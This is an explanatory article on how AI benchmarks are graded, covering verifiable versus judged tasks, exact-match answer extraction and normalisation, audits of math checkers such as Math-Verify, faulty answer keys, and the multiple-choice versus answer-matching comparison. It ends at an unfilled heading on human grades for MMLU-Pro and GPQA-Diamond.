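# Verifiable and Non-Verifiable Tasks in AI Benchmarks: How Exact-Match and Free-Form Answers Are Graded and Compared

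## What a benchmark score is made of, and which tasks can be checked mechanically

A benchmark is a collection of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers run AI models on it to find out how good the models are at something. Most of these models are large language models, programs that read text (the prompt) and write text in reply (the response). Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and buyers and regulators use them to compare models.

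Some benchmarks contain only verifiable tasks, in which a fixed mechanical procedure can mark any answer right or wrong. Examples are a sum with one answer and a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. Other benchmarks contain non-verifiable tasks, such as writing a report or giving medical advice, in which a person, or a model standing in for a person, has to judge the answer. Both kinds of benchmark often produce a percentage, but the percentages are calculated differently, and it takes some care to work out what either one shows about the model.

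### One question, from prompt to score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, separates a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is exact match, which accepts a response only if its final answer equals the recorded one.

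Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A baker sells 12 rolls before noon and twice as many after. How many does she sell in all?" The evaluator's program puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to give the answer last. The model writes a few lines of working that end in 36. A grader then scores the response. Here the grader is a short program that picks out the last number, compares it with the reference answer (the answer the benchmark's makers recorded as correct) and returns 1 because the two match. The published percentage is the average score over all the questions. For another benchmark, the grader might be a test suite, a doctor or a second language model.

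Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same question can produce a different answer. For this reason, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs several attempts per task. It calls each attempt a trial and the complete record of it a transcript. In an older method, the evaluator supplies the candidate answers and checks the probability the model assigns to each, without having the model write anything. The model gets the mark if the right answer has the highest probability. Open Evals, a team at Hugging Face, points out that this can score a model too highly if it would have written something else.

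The percentage also depends on much besides the model. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, treats a score as a property of the whole system, including the prompt, sampling settings, hardware and grader. One of Lambert's examples is Terminal-Bench 2, which tests models on tasks at a computer's command line. Rerunning it with time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points.

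### The grading problem

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the grader's job into set notation. Write $Q$ for the question, $F$ for the model and $R = F(Q)$ for its response. Let $A_Q$ be the set of correct answers to $Q$, a subset of all the finite outputs that a model could produce. Grading then means deciding whether

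$$R \in A_Q.$$

What kind of grader can do this depends on how large $A_Q$ is and how clear its edge is.

Correct answers to the question "What is 17 + 25?" include "42", "42.0", "forty-two" and any sentence that arrives at that number. These all have the same value, so a program can reduce the response to a number and compare it with 42. Algebraic answers have infinitely many equivalent forms, but a rule-based checker can often determine whether two expressions are equal.

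The question "Why did the Titanic sink?" has many correct answers, such as "It struck an iceberg", "An iceberg opened the hull" and "The ship hit ice and flooded". People agree well enough on which responses are right, but nobody could list them all, and a program that compared strings would reject most of them. The grader has to recognise meaning, which in practice requires a person or a language model. Using a language model to decide whether a response means the same as the reference answer is called answer matching.

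The last example is a request to write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died. Chandak and colleagues assume that every response has a definite truth value, which makes $A_Q$ a well-defined set. A condolence letter has no truth value, only better and worse versions, and thoughtful readers will disagree about where "acceptable" begins. A grader can score the letter against a list of criteria (a rubric) or decide which of two letters is better (pairwise comparison), but neither procedure tests whether the letter belongs to a defined set.

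Grading can be easy even when the set of correct answers, $A_Q$, is enormous. If a task asks for any sentence of exactly ten words that ends in "harbour", for example, a few lines of code can check a response. But a large $A_Q$ undermines comparison with a single reference answer. Chandak and colleagues describe a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and links) containing a cycle. Comparing a response with a reference graph means working out whether the two are the same under relabelling, and it would fail a correct graph of another shape. Looking for a cycle in the response itself is simpler.

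Even in mathematics, many problems seem to lack an answer that rules can check. *CAPE* (2025), a paper on training models against checkable specifications, cites a count by Su and colleagues in which only 60.3% of the mathematical problems analysed had a single-term numerical answer that rules could check. For complex questions across several fields, the share was 45.4%. The figures would differ for another collection of problems.

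### Answer format and type of check

Whether a model picks from given options or writes freely is a separate question from whether its answer is scored by a mechanical procedure or by judgement. A program that sorts a list, for example, can be written in many correct ways, but the criterion for correctness is objective. People often use "open-ended" as though it meant "needs a judge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, comes close to this by defining open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define.

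| | Mechanical check | Judged check |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained answer** | A multiple-choice question with an answer key | A choice among four headlines, where readers rate the choice |
| **Free-form answer** | Code that must pass tests; a number the model works out | A report; medical advice; a condolence letter |

Code sits in the bottom-left cell, and people misclassify it more often than any other case. Two programmers can solve the same problem with different variable names, layouts and algorithms, so there is no single correct text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) counts programs as equivalent if they do the same thing, which in practice means that they pass the same test suite. The tests stand in for $A_Q$, so any gaps in them affect the grading.

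The top-right cell is nearly empty in practice because once the readers have agreed on the best headline and written it down, they have made an answer key that a program can use to do the marking. The marking still depends on the readers' judgement, but they made it earlier and it isn't visible in the score.

Benchmark makers have relied heavily on exact match. In the review by Bean and colleagues, which covers conference papers up to 2024, free response was the most common answer format, yet 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used no other metric. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, and very few benchmarks relied on either alone.

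### Several ways of being hard to check

The right-hand column is less uniform than it looks. Majumdar offers the most formal account of what goes wrong there. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the target output. The reliability ceiling of a task is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the output and $I(X;Y)$ the part of it that the prompt removes. The shortfall splits into two terms, $1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$. More information could in principle close the first gap, $\delta_r$. Nothing can close the second, $\delta_u$, because it depends on taste or on who is reading. With both at zero a task is fully verifiable, as with arithmetic or completely specified code. If only $\delta_r$ is above zero the task is "ideally verifiable", and Majumdar puts medical diagnosis here, since further tests can help. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a positive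 $\delta_u$ and are unverifiable.

This usefully separates missing facts from missing standards, but it leaves out how hard an answer is to check. The facts may fully determine a diagnosis that still takes a specialist, or an autopsy, to establish. *CAPE* leaves out the same difficulty when it proposes to test verifiability by asking whether there is a fact of the matter. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a good counterexample. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and there is a fact of the matter about whether it benefits the general population, but finding out would take years, which is too long for a benchmark.

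The effort needed to check an answer varies a great deal, even among tasks with clear right answers. In the same essay's examples, a Sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking can also be hard because of the knowledge it requires. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, found that tasks fell into two clusters by how accurately models could check them. In the harder cluster, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it, as with recalling a fact.

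*three years of progress in 500 lines of code* relays a common argument that even peer review often fails to show how much a research idea will matter, so only its later effect in the world can settle the question. Much ordinary work is also hard to check because nobody has defined success precisely. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it.

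Benchmark makers can remove some of this difficulty by doing the laborious part of grading once, in advance, so whether a task is verifiable depends partly on what they supply with it. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and running thorough tests can replace tedious code review. For "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check many responses, but an obscure name still has to be looked up.

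*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into three classes. Easy-to-verify problems have answers that simple rules can grade, such as those in five sets of competition mathematics questions, including AIME 2024 and 2025. Hard-to-verify problems also have objectively correct answers, but recognising one takes reasoning, because the answer may be an equation or a matrix that a model could write in many ways. The paper's examples are physics problems, graded by OpenAI's o3 model. Non-verifiable tasks are subjective and have no definitive reference answer, like the chat requests in AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard 2.0, where a model judges which response is better.

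The boundary between the first two classes depends on the checking software available. When Aggarwal and colleagues selected training problems, they counted one as hard to verify if a rule-based program such as math-verify, which compares mathematical expressions, could not validate its final answer. A better program would move some problems across the boundary without any change to the problems themselves. Aggarwal and colleagues still class the hard-to-verify problems as verifiable because a right answer exists. Under the stricter definition, which requires a fixed mechanical procedure, these problems are non-verifiable until someone writes a program that can check them.

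Other papers divide the tasks differently. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of verification methods, classifies open-ended chat and safety as "hard to verify". It also includes Olympiad mathematics, because graders may care about the creativity of a solution as well as its final answer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) uses the label for healthcare and business applications. *CL-bench* (2026), whose tasks require a model to learn from material in the prompt, uses a language model as its grader because some answers are hard to grade with fixed rules and some tasks allow several correct solutions.

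The label "hard to verify" seems to group different kinds of tasks that share only the lack of an easy check. How far a score can be trusted depends on why that check is missing. If checking is expensive, a benchmark maker can pay experts to check a sample and find out how often the cheaper grader errs. If the outcome comes late, the maker can wait or use old cases whose outcomes are known. For the condolence letter, no amount of money or waiting would produce an answer key, and the most anyone can measure is how far readers agree. A judge's accuracy on physics answers is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on letters.

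### How graders changed

Early graders compared strings, as in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark from 2016. Where wording could vary, researchers counted overlapping words with metrics such as BLEU and F1. BLEU scores the short word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer. F1 balances the share of the response's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the response. Both approaches seemed inadequate for chat models, because an open request has no single reference answer, and from 2023 benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval used a language model as judge. Training at that time relied on human preferences. People chose between responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and developers trained the chat model to score well with it. From 2024 developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which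 the model earns a reward only if a checker, such as a test suite, passes its response. The same kind of program then produced both the training signal and the benchmark score. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is even roughly true, verifiable benchmarks test models on the kinds of tasks where training has been most effective.

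### Validity, reliability and the two grading errors

Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how much evidence the score provides for a claim about the phenomenon of interest. A poor choice of tasks can undermine validity before any grading starts. NAAIMES warn that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what people actually care about. For example, a benchmark of medical licensing questions may have a flawless answer key and still be weak evidence of how well a model would advise a frightened patient.

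Grading is reliable if the same responses get the same score when they are graded again. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from educational testing, distinguishes agreement between raters from one rater's agreement with their own earlier marks, and both apply to model judges. Scores can also vary when the model is rerun. During the development of the Olmo 3 model, Lambert and colleagues found a standard deviation across three runs of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broader exam. That variation comes at least partly from new responses, so a perfectly reliable grader would not remove it.

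A grader can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance, or false positive) or fail a right one (a false rejection, or false negative). A string matcher that fails "an iceberg opened the hull" because the reference answer is "it struck an iceberg" makes a false rejection, and it will make the same one every time. Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

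The reference answer can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, includes one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, with oganesson as the official answer. Lambert objects that oganesson is probably solid and reactive, and exists only as a handful of atoms made in laboratories. An exact-match grader that applied this key correctly would still mark a chemist's answer of radon wrong.

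## Exact match: extracting, normalising and comparing short answers

A program that grades short answers by exact match extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares the result with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a free checker for mathematical answers, works this way. People write the rules for each step by hand, and two reasonable sets of rules can give the same responses very different scores.

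### Finding the final answer

Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the baker with "12 + 24 = 36, so she sells 36 rolls, enough to fill 3 boxes." A program that takes the last number in the response would extract 3 and mark a correct answer wrong. To avoid this, evaluators usually tell the model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, which mathematicians use for typesetting. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit takes the answer from the last box in the response by default, but users can set a different pattern, according to the company's guide *Math (natural language)*.

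Models don't always use the box, so many checkers have fallbacks. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* looks for a box, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and finally for the last number. Math-Verify tries its patterns from the most specific answer format to the most general and keeps the first match it can turn into a mathematical expression.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the extraction rule alone can change a score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered GSM8K's 1,319 test questions once, and the same saved text was scored with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

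The same model produced an even wider gap in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026). The prompt told it to end with a line beginning "Answer:", but it had been trained to box its answer and often did only that. It gave eight responses to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the competition benchmark MATH. A checker that looked only for the "Answer:" line scored the model at 18.55%. Also checking for a box raised the score to 78.15%, and switching to Math-Verify, which compares answers by algebra instead of as strings, raised it to 96.35%. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models and also found that scores depended heavily on the rule.

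Most readers take a score on a mathematics benchmark as a measure of mathematical ability, but a strict checker also penalises models for ignoring formatting instructions. That penalty is fair if the score is meant partly to measure instruction-following, and software that had to read the answer would fail in the same way. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to require the exact sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In February 2025 its maintainers used Math-Verify to re-score all 3,751 models submitted to it. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), models gained 4.66 points on average, equivalent to 61 more correct answers on the 1,324 hardest MATH problems. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models typically boxed their answers and the old checker couldn't read that format.

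Training can also change how a model writes its answers, so the choice of checker can affect whether the training appears to help. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* describes a method that teaches Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly and, as a side effect, to write plainer final answers. Under the checker that looked only for "Answer:", the model's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% after training. Under Math-Verify, it fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. A second pass that also read the "Answer:" lines recovered 3.23 points, so most of the apparent loss came from extraction.

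Lenient extraction rules can also let wrong answers pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checkers on 120 mathematical responses known to be wrong. A checker that took the first number in the response passed 100 of them. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer cut this to 28, and a stricter test of the number itself cut it to zero. The test cases came from a deliberate search for weaknesses, so the error rate on ordinary responses would probably be much lower.

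### Normalising and comparing

Normalisation removes differences that the rule's writer assumes shouldn't affect the mark. ModelScope's code deletes spaces, dollar signs and final full stops, and rewrites LaTeX's several fraction commands as one. It also deletes units, from a list that includes "monkey", "soldier" and "pie" as well as "cm" and "m". Deleting units lets "10 cm" match a reference of 10, but it also makes "10 cm" and "10 m" the same answer.

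Graders commonly compare the extracted, normalised answer with the reference in one of three ways. String comparison accepts the answer only if its characters are identical to those of the reference. Numerical comparison converts both to decimals and accepts a difference within some tolerance. Symbolic comparison converts both to algebraic expressions, usually with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. Of the three, only symbolic comparison can establish that $x^2 - 2x + 1$ equals $(x-1)^2$.

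Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the extracted answers are `0.5`, `\frac{1}{2}.` (a LaTeX fraction followed by a full stop) and `one half`, all of which are correct. Suppose also that the numerical checker can evaluate fractions. In the table, "clean-up" means removing the full stop and writing all fractions in the same way.

| Extracted answer | String comparison | Numerical comparison | Symbolic comparison |
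|---|---|---|---|
| `0.5` | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| `\frac{1}{2}.` | Accepted only after clean-up | Accepted only after clean-up | Depends on how the checker handles the full stop |
| `one half` | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Some string-based checkers have a special rule that rewrites 0.5 as a fraction, but the rule doesn't cover 0.25. A checker that compares numerical values needs no such rule. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, which documents one such checker, shows it accepting 0.5 for `\frac{1}{2}`.

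The full stop does not change the answer's mathematical meaning, and ModelScope's code removes it before comparing answers. But *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found that Math-Verify rejected this exact string in both configurations tested.

Answers written in words, such as "one half", are hard to normalise with rules. ModelScope's code tries to convert number words into digits, but a converter that covers only whole numbers could wrongly turn "one half" into 1. Separate rules could handle "one half" and "half of one", but people can always find another wording. A language model can match such answers more easily.

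### An audit with answers known to be correct

Xin's September 2026 audit measures how often checkers reject correct answers, without anyone having to judge the answers. It takes a reference answer $g$ and applies a rewrite $T$ that cannot change the meaning, such as adding a space. Since $T(g)$ is still correct, any rejection is a false rejection. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, reveal false acceptances in the same way.

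The audit used 43 rewrites in 14 groups and 4,990 reference answers. Of the reference answers, 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the answers to existing benchmarks. Four checker configurations returned 307,420 verdicts. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle, so a program with no extraction step, for example, was not penalised for failing to extract a boxed answer.

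| Configuration | Correct rewrites accepted | Rewrites counted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 28,570 | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage checker: string, number, algebra | 87.3% | 31,266 | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (the default) | 79.9% | 31,266 | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
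| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | 22,953 | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

In earlier guidance, Hugging Face reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. But Xin's results suggest that much of the problem came from a full stop or line break after the answer, which better string cleaning would fix.

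The acceptance rates are not a ranking of quality. The third column shows that the inputs differ, although Xin describes them as identical. The string normaliser's 95.2% excludes sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Over all 31,266 rewrites, its rate would be about 87%, level with the three-stage checker's. Excluding the synthetic answers also narrows the range of rates to between 57.5% and 88.3% and puts the three-stage checker slightly ahead.

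The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs of reference and rewrite. About a quarter of those pairs use notation outside the scope of the plain-expression configuration, which inflates the figure. Even so, reporting only that Math-Verify was used leaves out a setting that can reverse many verdicts.

The three-stage checker failed differently from the others. It never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. An evaluation program that counts a crash as zero would still give the model no credit for those answers.

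This checker also accepted some wrong answers, and simple algebra explains why. Its numerical stage uses a relative tolerance $\tau = 10^{-4}$, so it accepts a response $p$ for a reference $g$ if

$$|p - g| \le \tau\,|g|.$$

If the response is off by one, then $|p - g| = 1$, and the condition becomes

$$|g| \ge \frac{1}{\tau} = 10{,}000.$$

For a reference of 5,000, the tolerance is 0.5, so the checker rejects 5,001. For 10,000, the tolerance is exactly 1, and the checker accepts 10,001. For a million, it accepts anything within 100. Xin's measurements match the derivation. The three-stage checker accepted none of the off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, while the other three configurations accepted none at any size. The three-stage checker's average acceptance rate over all sizes, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

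Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, whose answers are often large. A tolerance of $10^{-9}$ would let these errors through only when answers reach about a billion, but it would also reject 0.333333 as an answer to 1/3, where the relative error is one in a million. It would be better to require equality when the reference is a whole number and allow a tolerance only for decimals. ModelScope's code has the same $10^{-4}$ tolerance and, to allow for percentages, also accepts the reference multiplied or divided by 100, so it marks 3 as correct when the reference is 300.

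Xin did not estimate how much these faults affect a model's score. The audit applies its rewrites systematically, but real responses contain them in very different proportions. For example, a model that never puts a full stop inside its box is unaffected by the most common fault in the table.

### How often real responses get the wrong mark

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured errors on real output by collecting 8,000 responses from several models to questions from four mathematics datasets, with 1,000 questions taken from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 decisions, some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93).

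The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On every mathematics dataset, at least 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct (precision). The simplest checker accepted an average of 86% of the correct answers (recall), and the other two accepted 92% and 93%. The loopholes in tolerances and percentages can let wrong answers through, but this seems to happen rarely with model responses.

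Some rejected answers were equivalent to the reference but written differently. One gave $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ instead of $\binom{n}{4}$, and another gave an angle as 45° instead of $\pi/4$. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared checkers on individual cases. The strictest checker failed on differences in boxing and punctuation. Math-Verify handled small differences like these but had trouble with answers structured differently, such as a range in several pieces or several valid solutions to one question.

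Recall was much lower on a general-science dataset that includes physics and finance. Huang and colleagues measured 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47 for the same three checkers, so two of them rejected more than half of the correct answers. The questions have definite answers, but they can be written in more ways than the checkers' rules cover. Exact-match scores in such fields therefore depend partly on whether a model writes its answers in the same form as the answer key.

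Recall also fell as the models became more capable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models could solve and whose answers the rules handled badly. If they are right, false rejections lower stronger models' scores more, and a checker that was adequate for last year's models may understate the scores of this year's models.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how many rejected responses were actually correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. Prime Verifier, a common checker, rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then re-graded the rejected responses, and both judged about 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejection was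 ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

The abstract of *TinyV* misleadingly describes this as over 38% of model responses. The figure is the share of *rejected* responses that were correct, and it is compatible with fairly high recall. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the checker's recall is 0.93. The checker rejects 63 correct responses along with the 100 wrong ones, so 38.7% of the rejected responses (63 of 163) are correct. At the same recall, this share is larger for a better model.

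*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. It cites an experiment on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and made no false acceptances. An exact-match score in mathematics is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, if the reference answers are right.

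### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, as with the oganesson question in Humanity's Last Exam, even a perfect checker will reject correct answers and accept any that make the same mistake as the answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates grader errors from benchmark errors by having experts attribute each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. Benchmark errors include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong reference solutions. Grader errors came mainly from rule-based checkers that did not recognise answers written in an equivalent form or a different convention.

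Some errors in answer keys come from misunderstanding the problem. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found many keys in nine benchmarks that treated percentage growth or depreciation as linear when it is exponential. Other errors come from software. In the tax questions of the RuleArena benchmark, the program that generated the reference answers left out a rule, given in the instructions, that one amount could not fall below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored the rule and recalculated the answers, which changed 27 of 300. Under the original key, a model that followed the instructions correctly would have lost up to nine percentage points.

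Extraction can corrupt the answer key as well as the response. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a problem whose original solution correctly gives 6. The benchmark's software took the last boxed expression in the solution, which was part of a mathematical operation, so a different number became the official answer. On another question, three models each answered 1800 in all 20 attempts and got no credit, because the key rested on a wrong assumption about the time of day. Looking for answers that models consistently agree on but that differ from the key is an easy way to find suspicious questions, but someone still has to check them because models can share a mistake.

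Researchers tend to audit benchmarks they already suspect, so it is hard to say how common wrong answer keys are overall. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that tried to build a set of wrong labels from answers a model had apparently got wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were right, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The same study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that ask a model to write a database query.

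Faulty questions and answer keys can lower scores substantially on difficult benchmarks. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam and tested eight models on both versions. On average, accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been faulty. Few people have the expertise to write a correct key for very hard questions or to notice a mistake in one.

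### What to publish with an exact-match score

People often call exact match objective because no one makes a judgement while the program runs. The same response always gets the same mark if the checker and its settings stay the same, so another researcher needs to know both to reproduce the score.

A checker's name alone is not enough to identify how answers were graded. According to the change log in *MATH*, which describes how one evaluation program runs that benchmark, the maintainers added a score based on Math-Verify in February 2025 and changed which text they passed to it in August. Two people who graded the same responses before and after the August change could have reported different scores.

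Xin recommends reporting the checker's name, version, extraction settings and runtime. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol adds coverage, the share of responses for which the checker returned a verdict. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also recommends reporting the prompt, which determines where the answer should appear, and using the same checker for every model in a comparison. The answer key needs a version number too, because a corrected key is in effect a different benchmark. Publishing the raw responses may be more useful than any of these, since anyone could then apply a better checker or a corrected key without paying to run the model again.

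## Multiple-choice options and reference answers as ways to make open questions checkable

Answers to questions like "Why did the Titanic sink?" vary too much for exact match, so benchmark makers commonly use one of two other grading methods. In multiple choice, they list a few candidate answers under the question, and the model only has to name a letter, which a program compares with the correct one. In answer matching, the model writes a free-form answer, and a language model compares it with a reference answer. Both methods require a recorded correct answer, but they can lead to very different assessments of the same model.

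### How options change the task

With a free-form question, the model receives only the question $Q$. With multiple choice, it also receives one correct answer $a$ and several wrong ones, $w_1, \dots, w_n$, called distractors. Its response is

$$\hat{R} = F(Q, \{a, w_1, \dots, w_n\}),$$

and the grader marks it correct only if $\hat{R} = a$. Grading is now trivial, since only one response is acceptable. But Chandak and colleagues point out that the correct answer has become part of the input. The model no longer has to produce it, only to tell it apart from the distractors. It can sometimes do that by elimination, without knowing why the remaining option is right.

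One of their examples comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam-style questions with up to ten options each. The question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B worked out the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. That figure isn't among the ten options, so a model that saw them would have a strong hint to try again. Zero is also the only option without a unit, which could help a model that can't do the physics guess correctly.

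Models often start over when their answer isn't among the options, which makes their multiple-choice responses longer. Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost no more in total than evaluating them by multiple choice, even with a large model, DeepSeek-V3, as the matcher.

### Picking the answer without the question

To measure how well the correct answer can be predicted from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise on a random half of the test set. They then tested it on questions that were not used in training.

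| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% |

Adding more options doesn't solve the problem. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from MMLU's four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. Distractors written by a language model probably differ from correct answers in ways that another model can learn.

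Attempts to remove known shortcuts haven't worked well either. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out of four options. The classifier reached 83% on the second version, which has a single distractor per question to prevent this. GoldenSwag, a subset of the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag, was selected partly to reduce problems of this kind, but the classifier scored higher on it (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

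Some of this accuracy is luck. If the classifier can identify the answer to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/k$. Its 41% on MMLU-Pro then implies that $s$ is about 34%, and its 83% on TruthfulQA v2 implies 66%. Training on similar questions from the same benchmark also helped the classifier. Without this training, Qwen3-4B got 23% when Chandak and colleagues gave it only the MMLU-Pro options. A large part of MMLU-Pro is therefore answerable without the question, but it doesn't follow that models get the same part of their published scores that way, because a model that could exploit the options may still work from the question when it has one.

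### Matching answers on MATH

Removing the options removes this shortcut, but then a person or program has to grade the free-form answers. Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest level of the competition benchmark MATH. They treated the grades from Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, as correct.

The share of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, a grader that passes everything will agree with the true grades 70% of the time. Scott's $\pi$ corrects for agreement by chance:

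$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $m$ is the share of responses marked correct, averaged over the two graders. $\pi$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the grader that marks every response correct, $m$ is 0.85, $P_e$ is 0.745 and $\pi$ is −0.18.

| Method | Agreement with the true grade ($\pi$) |
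|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model accepting or rejecting each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice scored by the probability of each option | 0.07 |

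The small matcher beats the much larger judge because it only has to check whether the response is equivalent to the reference answer. A judge without the reference answer has to work out whether the response is right, which on these benchmarks takes almost as much ability as solving the problem.

The figure for ordinary multiple choice is low for a different reason. The program compares letters correctly, but choosing an option is a different task from producing an answer. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but failed to produce a correct answer without the options.

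Two methods can also produce nearly the same average accuracy while marking different questions correct. When the model had to accept or reject each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at that accuracy, a $\pi$ of 0.43 means that the verdict differed from the true grade on more than a quarter of the questions.

The matchers' near-perfect results depend on Math-Verify, which Xin's audit found can reject a correct answer because of a stray full stop. Some of the matchers' few apparent errors may therefore be correct verdicts. Matchers are also least necessary on benchmarks like MATH, where rules can already handle most answers.

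### Human grades on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

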